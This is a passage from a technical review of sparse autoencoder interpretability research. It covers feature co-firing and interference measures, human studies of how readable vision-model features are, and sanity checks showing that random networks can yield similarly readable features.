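Pairs of features can overlap heavily even when L0 is low. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features that all fire equally often, and exactly two fire on every token, so L0 is 2. If the features form 500 fixed pairs that always fire together, each feature has an overlap of 1 with its partner, and no reader could tell the partners apart by where they fire. If instead every pair of features is equally likely to fire together, any two have an overlap of about 0.0005.

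Averaging the co-firing rate over all pairs doesn't help, because L0 determines that average. If exactly k of p features fire on every token, the average pair fires together on this share of tokens:

k(k − 1) / (p(p − 1))

Costa and Tolooshams (2026) found in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that real TopK SAEs follow this formula closely when p excludes features that never fire. With 40 of 16,384 features active, the average pair fires together on about six tokens in a million. A useful report would give each feature's highest overlap with any other feature, and the distribution of those values, rather than this average.

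*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) instead computes how often each of the other features fires when a given feature does, rescales these rates to add up to one, and measures their entropy. The entropy is low if the same few features usually fire with the given one, and high if the features that fire with it keep changing. In the example with 1,000 features, the entropy would distinguish the fixed pairs from the random ones.

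*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) defines five measures of co-firing, and the choice between them can heavily affect the result. The overlap coefficient divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which the rarer one fires, so it is 1 whenever one feature fires only on tokens where the other does too. Simple matching is the share of tokens on which both features fire or neither does. It is nearly useless for sparse features, because two features that each fire on one token in 1,000 and never together would score 0.998. The phi coefficient is the correlation between the two on/off patterns. In the paper, features with similar directions had higher phi coefficients, although the relationship was weaker in the first layer than in layer 12.

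Rare features need a separate baseline. If one feature fires on 100 tokens and another on 10,000, their Jaccard similarity cannot exceed 0.01, even if the second fires on all 100 of those tokens. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as new if its best match in a standard SAE has a similarity below 0.1. Random firing sets of the same size often fell below that threshold too, so the paper compares each feature with 20 such sets.

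In a BatchTopK SAE, whether a feature fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the same token could give different co-firing counts in different batches. *MetaSAEs* (2026) avoids this by using 5 million tokens to set a fixed threshold for each feature that keeps its usual firing rate.

### Active sets that change with an adjective

If features add, describing a shovel as yellow should activate features for yellow without switching off the features for the shovel. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tested this with 200 sequences of prompts. Each sequence started with a prompt such as "This is a shovel" and then added up to five compatible adjectives before the noun. The researchers compared the features active on the noun in each prompt.

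Typically, 20% to 60% of the features active on the plain noun were no longer active once it had adjectives, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives. Suppose 50 features are active on the plain noun, and adding adjectives switches 20 of them off and 20 others on. L0 stays at 50, but the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of active features is 30/70, or 0.43.

A TopK SAE cannot fully pass this test because it limits the number of active features, so new ones have to displace old ones. But the main experiments used SAEs without such a limit. In simulations with known features, wide enough SAEs did behave additively, so not every SAE has to fail.

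Some of the loss may be correct. In "This is a shovel", the noun follows the article directly, and a feature for that grammatical position should switch off when an adjective comes between them. The experiment does not distinguish such features from those that represent the object.

The researchers looked at two other explanations. Absorption by a more specific feature could account for some losses, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed broadly the same pattern. Some features may also already have been used in an earlier layer. About 60% of the features lost in the middle layers were active when the researchers applied the same SAE to earlier layers. Around 80% of these had scores near zero on the noun in the layer where they disappeared, so they had faded rather than been strongly suppressed.

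The same work also compared active sets with human judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For each category, it ranked the members by how much their active features overlapped with those of the category name. The rankings were essentially uncorrelated with people's. Typicality is close to what a fuzzy membership degree should capture, but this test ignored how strongly each feature was active, so it doesn't show whether the relative activation of a single feature would match human judgements better.

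### Interference between active features

Two features with similar decoder directions can distort a reader's picture of what each contributes, but only if they fire together. The determiner pair in Pythia-160M, for instance, has similar directions but hardly ever fires on the same token. Costa and Tolooshams therefore define effective interference as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

The first factor is the cosine between the decoder directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both features fire, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their activations on those inputs. A pair that fires together often but weakly can give the same result as a pair that fires together rarely but strongly, so it helps to report the three factors separately.

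Suppose two features fire at strength 1 and their directions have a cosine of 0.5. The squared length of their combined output is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, and a third of it comes from the overlap between the two directions. The output along the first feature's direction is 1.5, so the feature's activation of 1 understates the output in that direction.

Costa and Tolooshams measured these interactions in four types of SAE, each with 16,384 features, trained on Pythia-160M. In the versions with the usual design, where encoder and decoder directions are separate, positive and negative interactions together amounted to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length. Because they partly cancelled, the net contribution was about 15–25%, so the net value alone can understate how large the interactions are.

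In versions whose encoder and decoder shared directions, the decoder directions became more similar overall during training, while effective interference fell from its peak. Training separated the features that fired together and left other pairs close, so judging the dictionary by its geometry alone would have been misleading.

Interference is not necessarily a fault. Costa and Tolooshams note that it measures how learned features combine, and that its sign does not show whether the reconstruction is accurate or the features are readable. Lowering L0, the number of active features, also does not reliably reduce interference. When they increased L0 in TopK SAEs, pairs of features fired together more often, but the average product of their activations fell, and net interference showed no consistent trend.

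An SAE can also account for co-firing when it selects features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes MP-SAE, which selects features one at a time, each based on what the previous ones left unexplained. Its dictionary can contain closely aligned features as long as they do not fire on the same input.

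## How well people understand learned features: a study of six vision models

Researchers can compute overlap, coverage and interference without asking people whether the features make sense. Asking people takes longer, and the design of the task can change the answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested people on SAE features from six vision models and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. They developed two new tasks after finding that people could beat chance on an established task even without seeing the images that illustrated the feature.

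### Word intrusion

Researchers first used word intrusion, an early test of this kind, in 2009 on topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same documents. *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) applied it to word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Each position in the list, or dimension, serves as a feature.

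For each dimension, they took the five words with the highest values and added an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that dimension but the top tenth of another. In the set "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet", the intruder is "quickly". Three online workers judged each set, and the majority decided. A single random guess would be right one time in six.

The experiment compared two ways of compressing the same word statistics. Singular value decomposition is dense, so every word has a value on every dimension. The sparse method requires values to be zero or positive and penalises their sum, much as the original SAE recipe does. With 300 dimensions, the average word had a value above zero on only 29 of them. Workers found the intruder for 46% of the dense dimensions and 92% of the sparse ones. At their best sizes, the two methods predicted people's similarity judgements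 and brain activity about equally well, so the dense vectors were useful but hard to read. But the methods differ in both sparsity and their treatment of negative values, and either difference could have contributed to the gap.

Later gains were smaller. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which accuracy rose from 57% on ordinary word vectors to 71% on sparse versions.

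Word intrusion tests cointension, the match between a set and a concept in the reader's mind, without needing a label. However, it uses only clear members and a clear outsider, so a rough concept is often enough to find the outsider. For example, "quickly" is the only adverb in its set, so a worker could pick it out without noticing that the other words are parts of a house.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the task to SAE features in a small language model. Each question has four passages that activate a feature to a similar degree and one that does not activate it. The researchers answered the questions themselves and were right 65% of the time across 56 features, where guessing would give 20%. They were right 78% of the time on the most strongly activating passages. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30%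 for one in seven.

In a variant of this task that comes closer to testing membership degrees, all five passages activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different tenth of the activation range than the other four. Paulo and Belrose gave this version only to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. It found a weak intruder 51% of the time when the other four passages were among the strongest. When the other four were weak, it did no better than chance, even if the intruder was strong. If activation measured how well a concept applied, the model should find a strong intruder among weak passages about as easily as a weak one among strong passages.

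### Neurons against dictionary features

Researchers who study vision models have mostly used a forced-choice task to test how well people understand features. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a feature and nine that barely activate it, then decides which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) used this task to compare neurons with dictionary features in two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. The team recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the quality checks. The features came from non-negative matrix factorization, a method related to the SAE in which all activations and directions are zero or positive. For each of 80 neurons per network, the team took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations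 on those images, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest.

| Network | Weakly activating images | Dictionary features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any category | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50 | Same categories as the strong ones | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16 | Same categories as the strong ones | 81.5% | 77.1% |

People did significantly better with dictionary features in all three experiments. The second and third experiments matched image categories to limit a shortcut. If the strongly activating images all show fish and the others show dogs, a participant can choose the new image of a fish without knowing whether the neuron responds to scales, fins or water. Matching the categories makes this harder, although the team found on inspection that the matching had only partly worked.

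The neurons of ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally readable, but ResNet50's dictionary features were more readable than VGG16's. ResNet50's feature directions were also spread over more neurons, which suggests that it has more superposition and that testing its neurons one by one understates how readable it is. These results don't transfer directly to SAEs, because each of these small dictionaries was fitted to the images that most strongly activated a single neuron.

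The forced-choice task tests cointension at the extremes, as word intrusion does. It doesn't test distinguishability, because the wrong image is one that barely activates the feature, not one that activates a similar feature.

### What people score by elimination

In the 2026 study, Colin and colleagues measured how accurately people made the forced choice without seeing what the feature responds to. They reran an earlier experiment on neurons in ResNet-50 and in ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. Participants could learn almost nothing about the neuron from these images, so they should have scored 50%.

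Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials), both significantly above chance. The weakly activating images were still on the screen, and people could use them to work out what the neuron did not detect. In one trial, it was easy to see that the neuron did not detect corn, which was enough to choose the right image.

The scores in the original experiment were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. After subtracting the control scores, Colin and colleagues find that the ranking reverses, because ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its control score and ResNet-50 is 23 points above.

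The reversal depends on how one corrects for elimination. Suppose that participants recognise the pattern on some trials and fall back on elimination for the rest. The share of trials on which they recognise it is then

(score − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

This gives 23/40, or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32. The two networks are tied under this correction. Neither calculation supports the original 3-point lead, and both imply that raw scores overstate how much people understood.

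### Clicking and describing

The two new tasks have no wrong option to eliminate. Colin and colleagues applied them to six vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from images with category labels. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text.

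The team trained a TopK SAE on the final output of each model, with 38 features active per patch. The dictionary for ViT-S had 3,840 features, and the others had 7,680 each. To test comparable features in every model, they used the same 559 images throughout, one for each broad category, and took the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each image. This gave 1,677 trials per model. Some features came up for several images, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

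In both tasks, participants saw a synthetic image designed to activate a feature as strongly as possible, nine real images that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it activates in those nine.

In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to fire. The score depends on the new image's heatmap, which participants did not see. Let p be the share of the image's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and let m be the share with a lower value than the heatmap's average. The score is

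s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value therefore scores 0.5, and a click on the highest-valued pixel scores 1. If 80% of the pixels are below average, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75 and one at the 40th scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but the average score for random clicks varies by image. It is 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.35 in this example. When a feature fires in one small spot, most of the image is below average, so m is high and random clicks score poorly. The scale therefore doesn't favour such features.

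The clicking task tests cointension more directly than the other human tests described here, because it compares where the reader expects the feature to fire with where it does. But a click records only the reader's best guess, not how far the reader thinks the concept applies elsewhere in the image. The task cannot test coverage, because every new image is one on which the feature was important, so a feature that missed half the examples of its concept would score no worse. It also doesn't test distinguishability, since two near-duplicate features for dogs' eyes could both score well.

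In the second task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Two scores measure the quality of the descriptions:

- Plausibility is the average similarity between the description and nine small crops, each taken from a strongly activating image around the point where the feature fires most. CLIP, which can compare text with images, computes the similarity.
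- Agreement is the average similarity between different participants' descriptions of the same feature, as computed by a language model.

Plausibility, which is measured with CLIP, also tests cointension. Agreement has no counterpart among the partition criteria. It tests whether readers arrive at a shared concept for a word, which cointension assumes they already have. Neither task tests complementarity or limited overlap, because participants see one feature at a time.

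### Results for the six models

The first three rows of the table show each model's median score, with clicking scores as percentages.

| Measure | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
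| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models of its size on clicking, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility look tiny because the scale is narrow, running from about 0.19 for descriptions paired with images from unrelated features to the highest score of 0.35.

Scoring with CLIP could have biased the results towards CLIP's own features, so Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models that compare text and images. ViT-B still scored higher than the four foundation models every time, and SigLIP's features ranked last even when SigLIP did the scoring.

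The clicking result is less secure because it changed when the team scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method. ViT-B fell to 73.8, DINOv3 to 72.4 and CLIP to 72.2. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and its lead over DINOv2 shrank from 15 points to 9. ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

Another objection is that the scores may reflect the SAEs rather than the models. The team trained a second SAE for each model from a different random start and looked for features that matched between the two. About half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 had a match, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Counting only the matched features changed the clicking scores by at most 3.3 points, and the two supervised models still scored highest.

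Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, correlating at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. They were most confident about DINOv2, whose features ranked last on clicking and agreement and second to last on plausibility. They evidently found its features easy to name, but often chose different names from one another and looked for them in the wrong places.

Studies that ask people whether a feature seems interpretable measure whether people feel that they understand it, and the DINOv2 result shows that this feeling can be misleading. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" for each feature. The 2009 poll on fuzzy systems also relied on people's opinions.

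### Focal features and fuzzy locality

The best predictor of these scores was whether a model's features fire in small parts of the image. Colin and colleagues call this locality and measure it on heatmaps with a formula known as Hoyer sparsity:

H = (√n − L₁/L₂) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels, L₁ is the sum of their values and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 1 if all the activation falls on one pixel and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them. In a heatmap of 10,000 pixels, H is 0.91 if 100 pixels are equally active and the rest are off, and 0.51 if 2,500 are.

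Across the six models, average locality correlated at 0.91 with clicking, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This is probably because a focal feature highlights something definite, such as a beak or a wheel, while people have to guess what the regions highlighted by a diffuse feature have in common.

The advantage of focal features probably isn't just a product of the scoring, although the tasks might also favour them for reasons unrelated to understanding. A reader could understand a feature for foggy scenes but have no particular place to click, and the crops used for plausibility could hide the fog. But the supervised models kept their lead when the team used whole images instead of crops, and the agreement score doesn't depend on heatmaps.

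The locality criterion for fuzzy rules rests on a similar idea, that a unit with a limited area of influence is easier to understand. But the area for a fuzzy rule is a range of inputs, such as temperatures below 10° with high humidity, while for the vision features it is part of a single image. A feature could fire on one small spot in every image, such as a beak in one and a hubcap in the next. It would then have high Hoyer sparsity, even though no compact range of inputs activates it.

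The fuzzy criterion also requires a rule to outweigh the other rules in its region, whereas Hoyer sparsity is computed for each feature separately. Two features that fire on the same eyes can both be perfectly focal even though neither dominates there. A closer equivalent would use the dominance score that Zhang and Wang defined for language models to check whether each feature supplies the largest share of the total activation on some set of patches. Nobody appears to have compared that measure with people's performance.

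Hoyer sparsity also ignores position, so 100 scattered pixels score the same as 100 in one block. The team measured grouping by the compressed size of each heatmap, since grouped activation compresses better. More compressible heatmaps were associated with better scores on all three measures, but the correlation was significant only for agreement.

### How little six models can establish

The other property that predicted understanding was broad agreement with human categories. Researchers measure this with an odd-one-out task, which tests whether the model picks the same item out of three as people do. The coarse version uses very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass. The fine version uses images that differ only in detail. Coarse agreement correlated with all three scores at about 0.85 on one dataset, but at 0.6 to 0.7 on a second, where the correlations were not significant.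 Fine agreement did not predict understanding, and neither did attending to the same parts of an image as people do.

Task performance was not a significant predictor either. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to show this. The correlation between clicking and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, was −0.48. By the usual approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off. The correlations with classification and with a second benchmark, for dividing scenes into objects, were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. Only the correlations with a third benchmark were close to zero.

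The positive findings are uncertain for the same reason. The correlation between locality and clicking is 0.91, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.99. The paper reports more than 30 correlations between a property of the models and one of the scores, and only the one between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, by Colin, Oliver and Serre, describes its figures as rank correlations, which use only the order of the models. The paper lists the scores for coarse agreement, so readers can check the reported correlation of 0.84 between coarse agreement and clicking. That figure is an ordinary correlation, which uses the size of the scores. The rank correlation is 0.77, below the 0.89 needed for significance at the 5%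 level with six models.

The models also differ in training data, training method and resolution, so any property that separates the supervised models from the rest will appear to predict readability. Comparing individual features would give thousands of data points instead of six, but most features received only one to three clicks, so their scores are noisy.

Changing one model and retesting it is a stronger design. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the clicking task on DINOv2 and on a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to match human judgements of image similarity. The study had 119 participants across these two models and DINOv3. The median score was 71.2 for the original DINOv2 and 86.8 for the fine-tuned version, which is about the same as ViT-B's score in the larger study.

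The fine-tuning used the fine kind of similarity, which had predicted nothing across the six models. The two results are compatible because the six models all scored between 83.5% and 87.8% on this measure, whereas fine-tuning raised DINOv2 from 86.8% to 95.5%. The differences among the six models could have been too small to show an effect that a larger change would produce.

Fine-tuning also made the features look more focal, so locality may explain why people understood them better. However, the researchers judged this by eye and did not report a locality score. They also found the new features less visually rich. In this one controlled comparison, the model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after fine-tuning.

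## Whether dictionary measurements predict human understanding

Researchers usually rely on computed measures, such as reconstruction error or the similarity of decoder directions, and assume that these reflect readability instead of testing it with people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on SAEs for images.

They trained 27 dictionaries of 12,288 features each, one for every combination of three SAE types, three vision models and three image collections. The SAE types were the original design, TopK, and MP-SAE, which selects features one at a time. The vision models were DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). The image collections were bird photographs, 100 classes from ImageNet, and Caltech101, a collection of object photographs.

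### An auto-interpretability score for images

To measure readability, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the auto-interpretability score that Bills and colleagues had designed for text:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe each of the 16 patches.
2. For a given feature, take the ten images with the highest average activation. Show the language model Gemma the captions and activations for five of them, and have it state the common concept in a sentence.
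3. Give Gemma this sentence and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. Gemma predicts the feature's activation on each of the 160 patches.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and true activations.

Gemma works with activations on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the feature's own maximum. It therefore predicts relative activation in steps of a tenth, which makes the score close to a test of cointension by degrees. However, a correlation ignores errors of scale. For the paper's example feature, green vegetation, Gemma predicted 8 or 9 for several patches with a true value of 5, and 0 for several with a true value of 1 or 2, but the score was still 0.76. As with DAME, Zhang and Wang's ranking test, a high score does not show that activation at half the maximum means half membership.

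The team checked the score in a survey of 16 participants with usable responses, who took 25 minutes on average. The survey covered two features from one MP-SAE, one for branches and one for water. For each feature, participants saw five strongly activating images with every patch marked low, medium or high, and wrote down the concept. They then predicted the marks for ten new images.

Six of the 20 test images had no activation to predict. On the other 14, Gemma tended to predict well on the same images as people did (correlation 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is some evidence that Gemma reads descriptions as people do. But the survey covered only two features, so it can hardly show whether the score ranks features by how well people understand them, which the comparison with other measures requires.

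### Seven measures that disagree

The table lists the other six measures. The paper does not mention fuzzy criteria, so the matches between its measures and those criteria are interpretations. The last column gives correlations with the auto-interpretability score, recalculated from the published scores of the 27 dictionaries.

| Measure | Definition | Nearest fuzzy criterion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
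| R² | Share of the variance in activations that the SAE reconstructs | Error-free reconstruction | 0.22 |
| Share active | L0 divided by the number of features | Limited overlap | −0.18 |
| Coherence | Highest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two decoder directions | Distinguishability | −0.16 |
| Connectivity | Share of feature pairs that co-fire on at least one image | Distinguishability | 0.23 |
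| Out-of-distribution score | One minus the cosine between a decoder direction and the closest real patch, averaged over features | Normality, loosely | 0.04 |
| Monosemanticity Score | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | None | −0.33 |

Connectivity resembles the possibility measure but records only whether two sets share any members. The out-of-distribution score resembles normality because it is low when every feature has a real patch that closely matches its direction. The Monosemanticity Score has no counterpart because partition criteria do not require the members of a set to look alike.

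None of the six correlations is strong. The largest is −0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.63 to 0.05 based on 27 dictionaries. This interval is too narrow because the dictionaries share models and images, so they are not independent. The measures did not include locality, the property that best predicted people's scores in the six-model study.

Chiaburu and colleagues count a correlation as high if it is at least 0.6. Only the three pairings of the share active, coherence and the out-of-distribution score reach that threshold. Two of these correlations are unexpected. For example, sparse features and dissimilar directions are supposed to go together, but the sparser dictionaries had more similar directions. Averages by SAE type suggest why these correlations are so strong.

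| SAE type | Share active | Coherence | Monosemanticity Score | Auto-interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| MP-SAE | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The share active barely varies within a type, so its correlation with coherence comes almost entirely from differences between the three types, which also differ in many other ways. In the table, MP-SAE has the highest auto-interpretability score but the lowest Monosemanticity Score, so which dictionary is best depends heavily on the measure.

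Some of the measures could hardly have correlated with anything. Connectivity is exactly 1 in 23 of the 27 dictionaries. This is because a feature counts as active on an image if it fires on any patch, and each collection has thousands of images, so almost every pair of features is active together on at least one image. Coherence depends only on the most similar pair out of 75 million, so one duplicate raises it to 1. It reached 1 in four of the TopK dictionaries.

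The dictionaries are also unusual. In the original SAEs, about 6,000 features are active on every patch, which is more than most people would call sparse. Their coherence is 0.3146 with DINOv2 and 0.2111 with the other two models, regardless of which of the three image collections is used. Those values are close to what 12,288 random directions would give, so training seems to have barely moved the decoder directions from their random starting points.

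More fundamentally, the study compares dictionaries, but someone choosing which feature to trust needs to compare features. A measure could rank the features within each dictionary correctly even if its average is uninformative about the dictionary. Zhang and Wang, for example, compared pairs of features within a dictionary and found that those with similar decoder directions tend to have similar labels. The auto-interpretability averages also cover only the 200 features with the highest average activation, fewer than 2% of each dictionary.

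### The Monosemanticity Score and people's judgements

The Monosemanticity Score comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which tested it on people with a much better result. Let μ(x) be a feature's relative activation on image x, and let s(x, y) be the similarity of two images according to a separate vision model. The score is meant to be an average similarity in which strongly activating pairs count most:

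MS = Σ μ(x) μ(y) s(x, y) / Σ μ(x) μ(y), summed over pairs of different images

In the human study, workers on Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks, saw two grids of 16 images. Each grid held the images that most strongly activated one unit, either an SAE feature or an ordinary neuron. The workers chose the grid whose images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. The study covered 1,000 pairs of units and 71 workers. Each pair received three answers, and the majority decided the result.

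The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, 71% for differences of 0.2 to 0.3, and 93% for 0.5 to 0.6. For the widest gap, 0.8 to 0.9, the paper gives 93.5% in one place and 100% in another.

The overall figure depends on the mix of pairs, and the researchers deliberately included about as many pairs with wide score gaps as with narrow ones. In one of the SAEs they drew features from, scores averaged 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so two features picked at random would usually differ by about 0.2 or less. For gaps that small, people agreed with the score only 56% to 71% of the time.

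This study and the one by Chiaburu and colleagues can both be right, partly because they seem to have computed different quantities. The formula printed in the original paper divides by the number of image pairs instead of by their total weight. The paper cannot have computed its results this way, because some of its features score 1.00, which under the printed formula would require every pair of images to activate the feature fully and look identical. Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed formula, and this changes which features score highly.

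Suppose one feature fires at full strength on 1% of images, which have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. Another fires at about half its maximum on nearly all images, which have an average similarity of 0.1. Dividing the weighted sum of similarities by the total weight gives 0.9 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. Dividing it by the number of pairs instead gives 0.00009 and 0.025, so the indiscriminate feature scores higher.

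The results fit this explanation. In the original paper, SAEs with fewer active features scored higher, averaging 0.37 with one active feature and 0.07 with 50. In the later study, the score falls as the dictionaries become sparser. SAE features also scored far above the model's own neurons in the original paper, whereas Chiaburu and colleagues found that DINOv2's neurons scored slightly higher than the SAE on bird images (0.060 versus 0.050). The SAE had the higher auto-interpretability score in their comparison (0.35 versus 0.28).

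The scores also depend on which vision model measures similarity. In the original paper, ordinary neurons in the same network averaged 0.01 when similarity was measured with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a version of CLIP. Chiaburu and colleagues used a different vision model to measure similarity for each of their three models, so scores for different models are not on the same scale. The images affect the scores too, and the bird photographs gave the highest score for every combination of model and SAE type, probably because any two photographs of birds look fairly alike.

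Even with a common formula, the measures may disagree because they test different things. The workers judged whether the top images resembled one another, which is close to what the Monosemanticity Score computes. The auto-interpretability score depends on whether a description predicts the feature's activation on each patch. A feature for blue surfaces might fire on cars, birds and swimming pools. Its images would look unrelated as wholes, but the description "blue surfaces" would predict its activations well.

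### Readable features from random networks

Even if the scores agreed with human judgments, it would still be unclear what a good score shows about the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In two versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the other randomised those too. A third version used the weights from before training began. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

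For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 features, and the team scored the labels by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised networks' scores differed more in the smallest models. SAEs with a much smaller dictionary and only four active features reconstructed activations clearly worse, but their labels scored about as well.

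The labels may have been correct. Many features of the random networks fire on a single word, such as "papers" or "tasks", and a label naming that word predicts well when they fire. Such features are readable as fuzzy sets. They exist because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so the SAE recovers categories of the input that the network never had to learn. Partition criteria have the same limit, because a division of temperature into cold, mild and hot is equally readable whether or not a controller uses it.

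Heap and colleagues found a measurement that does separate the two cases. They took the passages that activate a feature most and computed how its activation spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires only on "papers" has H = 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has H = 3. In the trained models, average H rose in later layers, but in the random models, features stayed tied to a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that fired on many tokens and still had accurate labels. A high H alone proves little, since the control also had a high H but useless labels.

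By contrast, Bricken and colleagues had found that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and SAEs had recovered much more structure from trained chess-playing models than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the first result agrees with their own on small models, and that chess concepts, such as a fork, need not be rare in the way that most words are. They claim only that average scores cannot show whether SAEs find anything beyond what a random network contains.

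### Dictionaries with random parts

Part of the dictionary can also be random while the network is trained. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. One baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values. Another lets each direction move but keeps its cosine with the random starting direction at 0.8 or above. A third fixes the encoder weights at random values, so training can set only the threshold at which a feature fires and the direction it writes.

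The paper compares the trained SAEs with the best baseline on each test. Auto-interpretability was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.87 for the baseline. The table gives the other results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features. Probing measures how accurately the single most relevant feature detects a concept such as sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French.

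| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because no single baseline matches them on every test. An appendix reports 30 comparisons for each measure, covering two SAE types and three choices of model and layer. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

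The baseline that stays near its start is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where training can set u to any direction perpendicular to r. If u points along a concept, the result has a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept. Korznikov and colleagues prove that such a direction has practically no chance of matching a given concept exactly, but partial matches are easy. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with the concept. The editing score then fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so partial matching doesn't explain a good part of the performance.

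The version with a fixed encoder matters most for the fuzzy criteria because membership degrees come from the encoder. Both baselines that restrict the decoder still let the encoder learn which tokens activate each feature. An auto-interpretability score depends only on those tokens, so restricting the decoder barely lowers it. With the encoder fixed at random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so training makes a large difference to whether a feature's firing matches a description. But 30% is still a lot for random detectors, so a few impressive examples are poor evidence.

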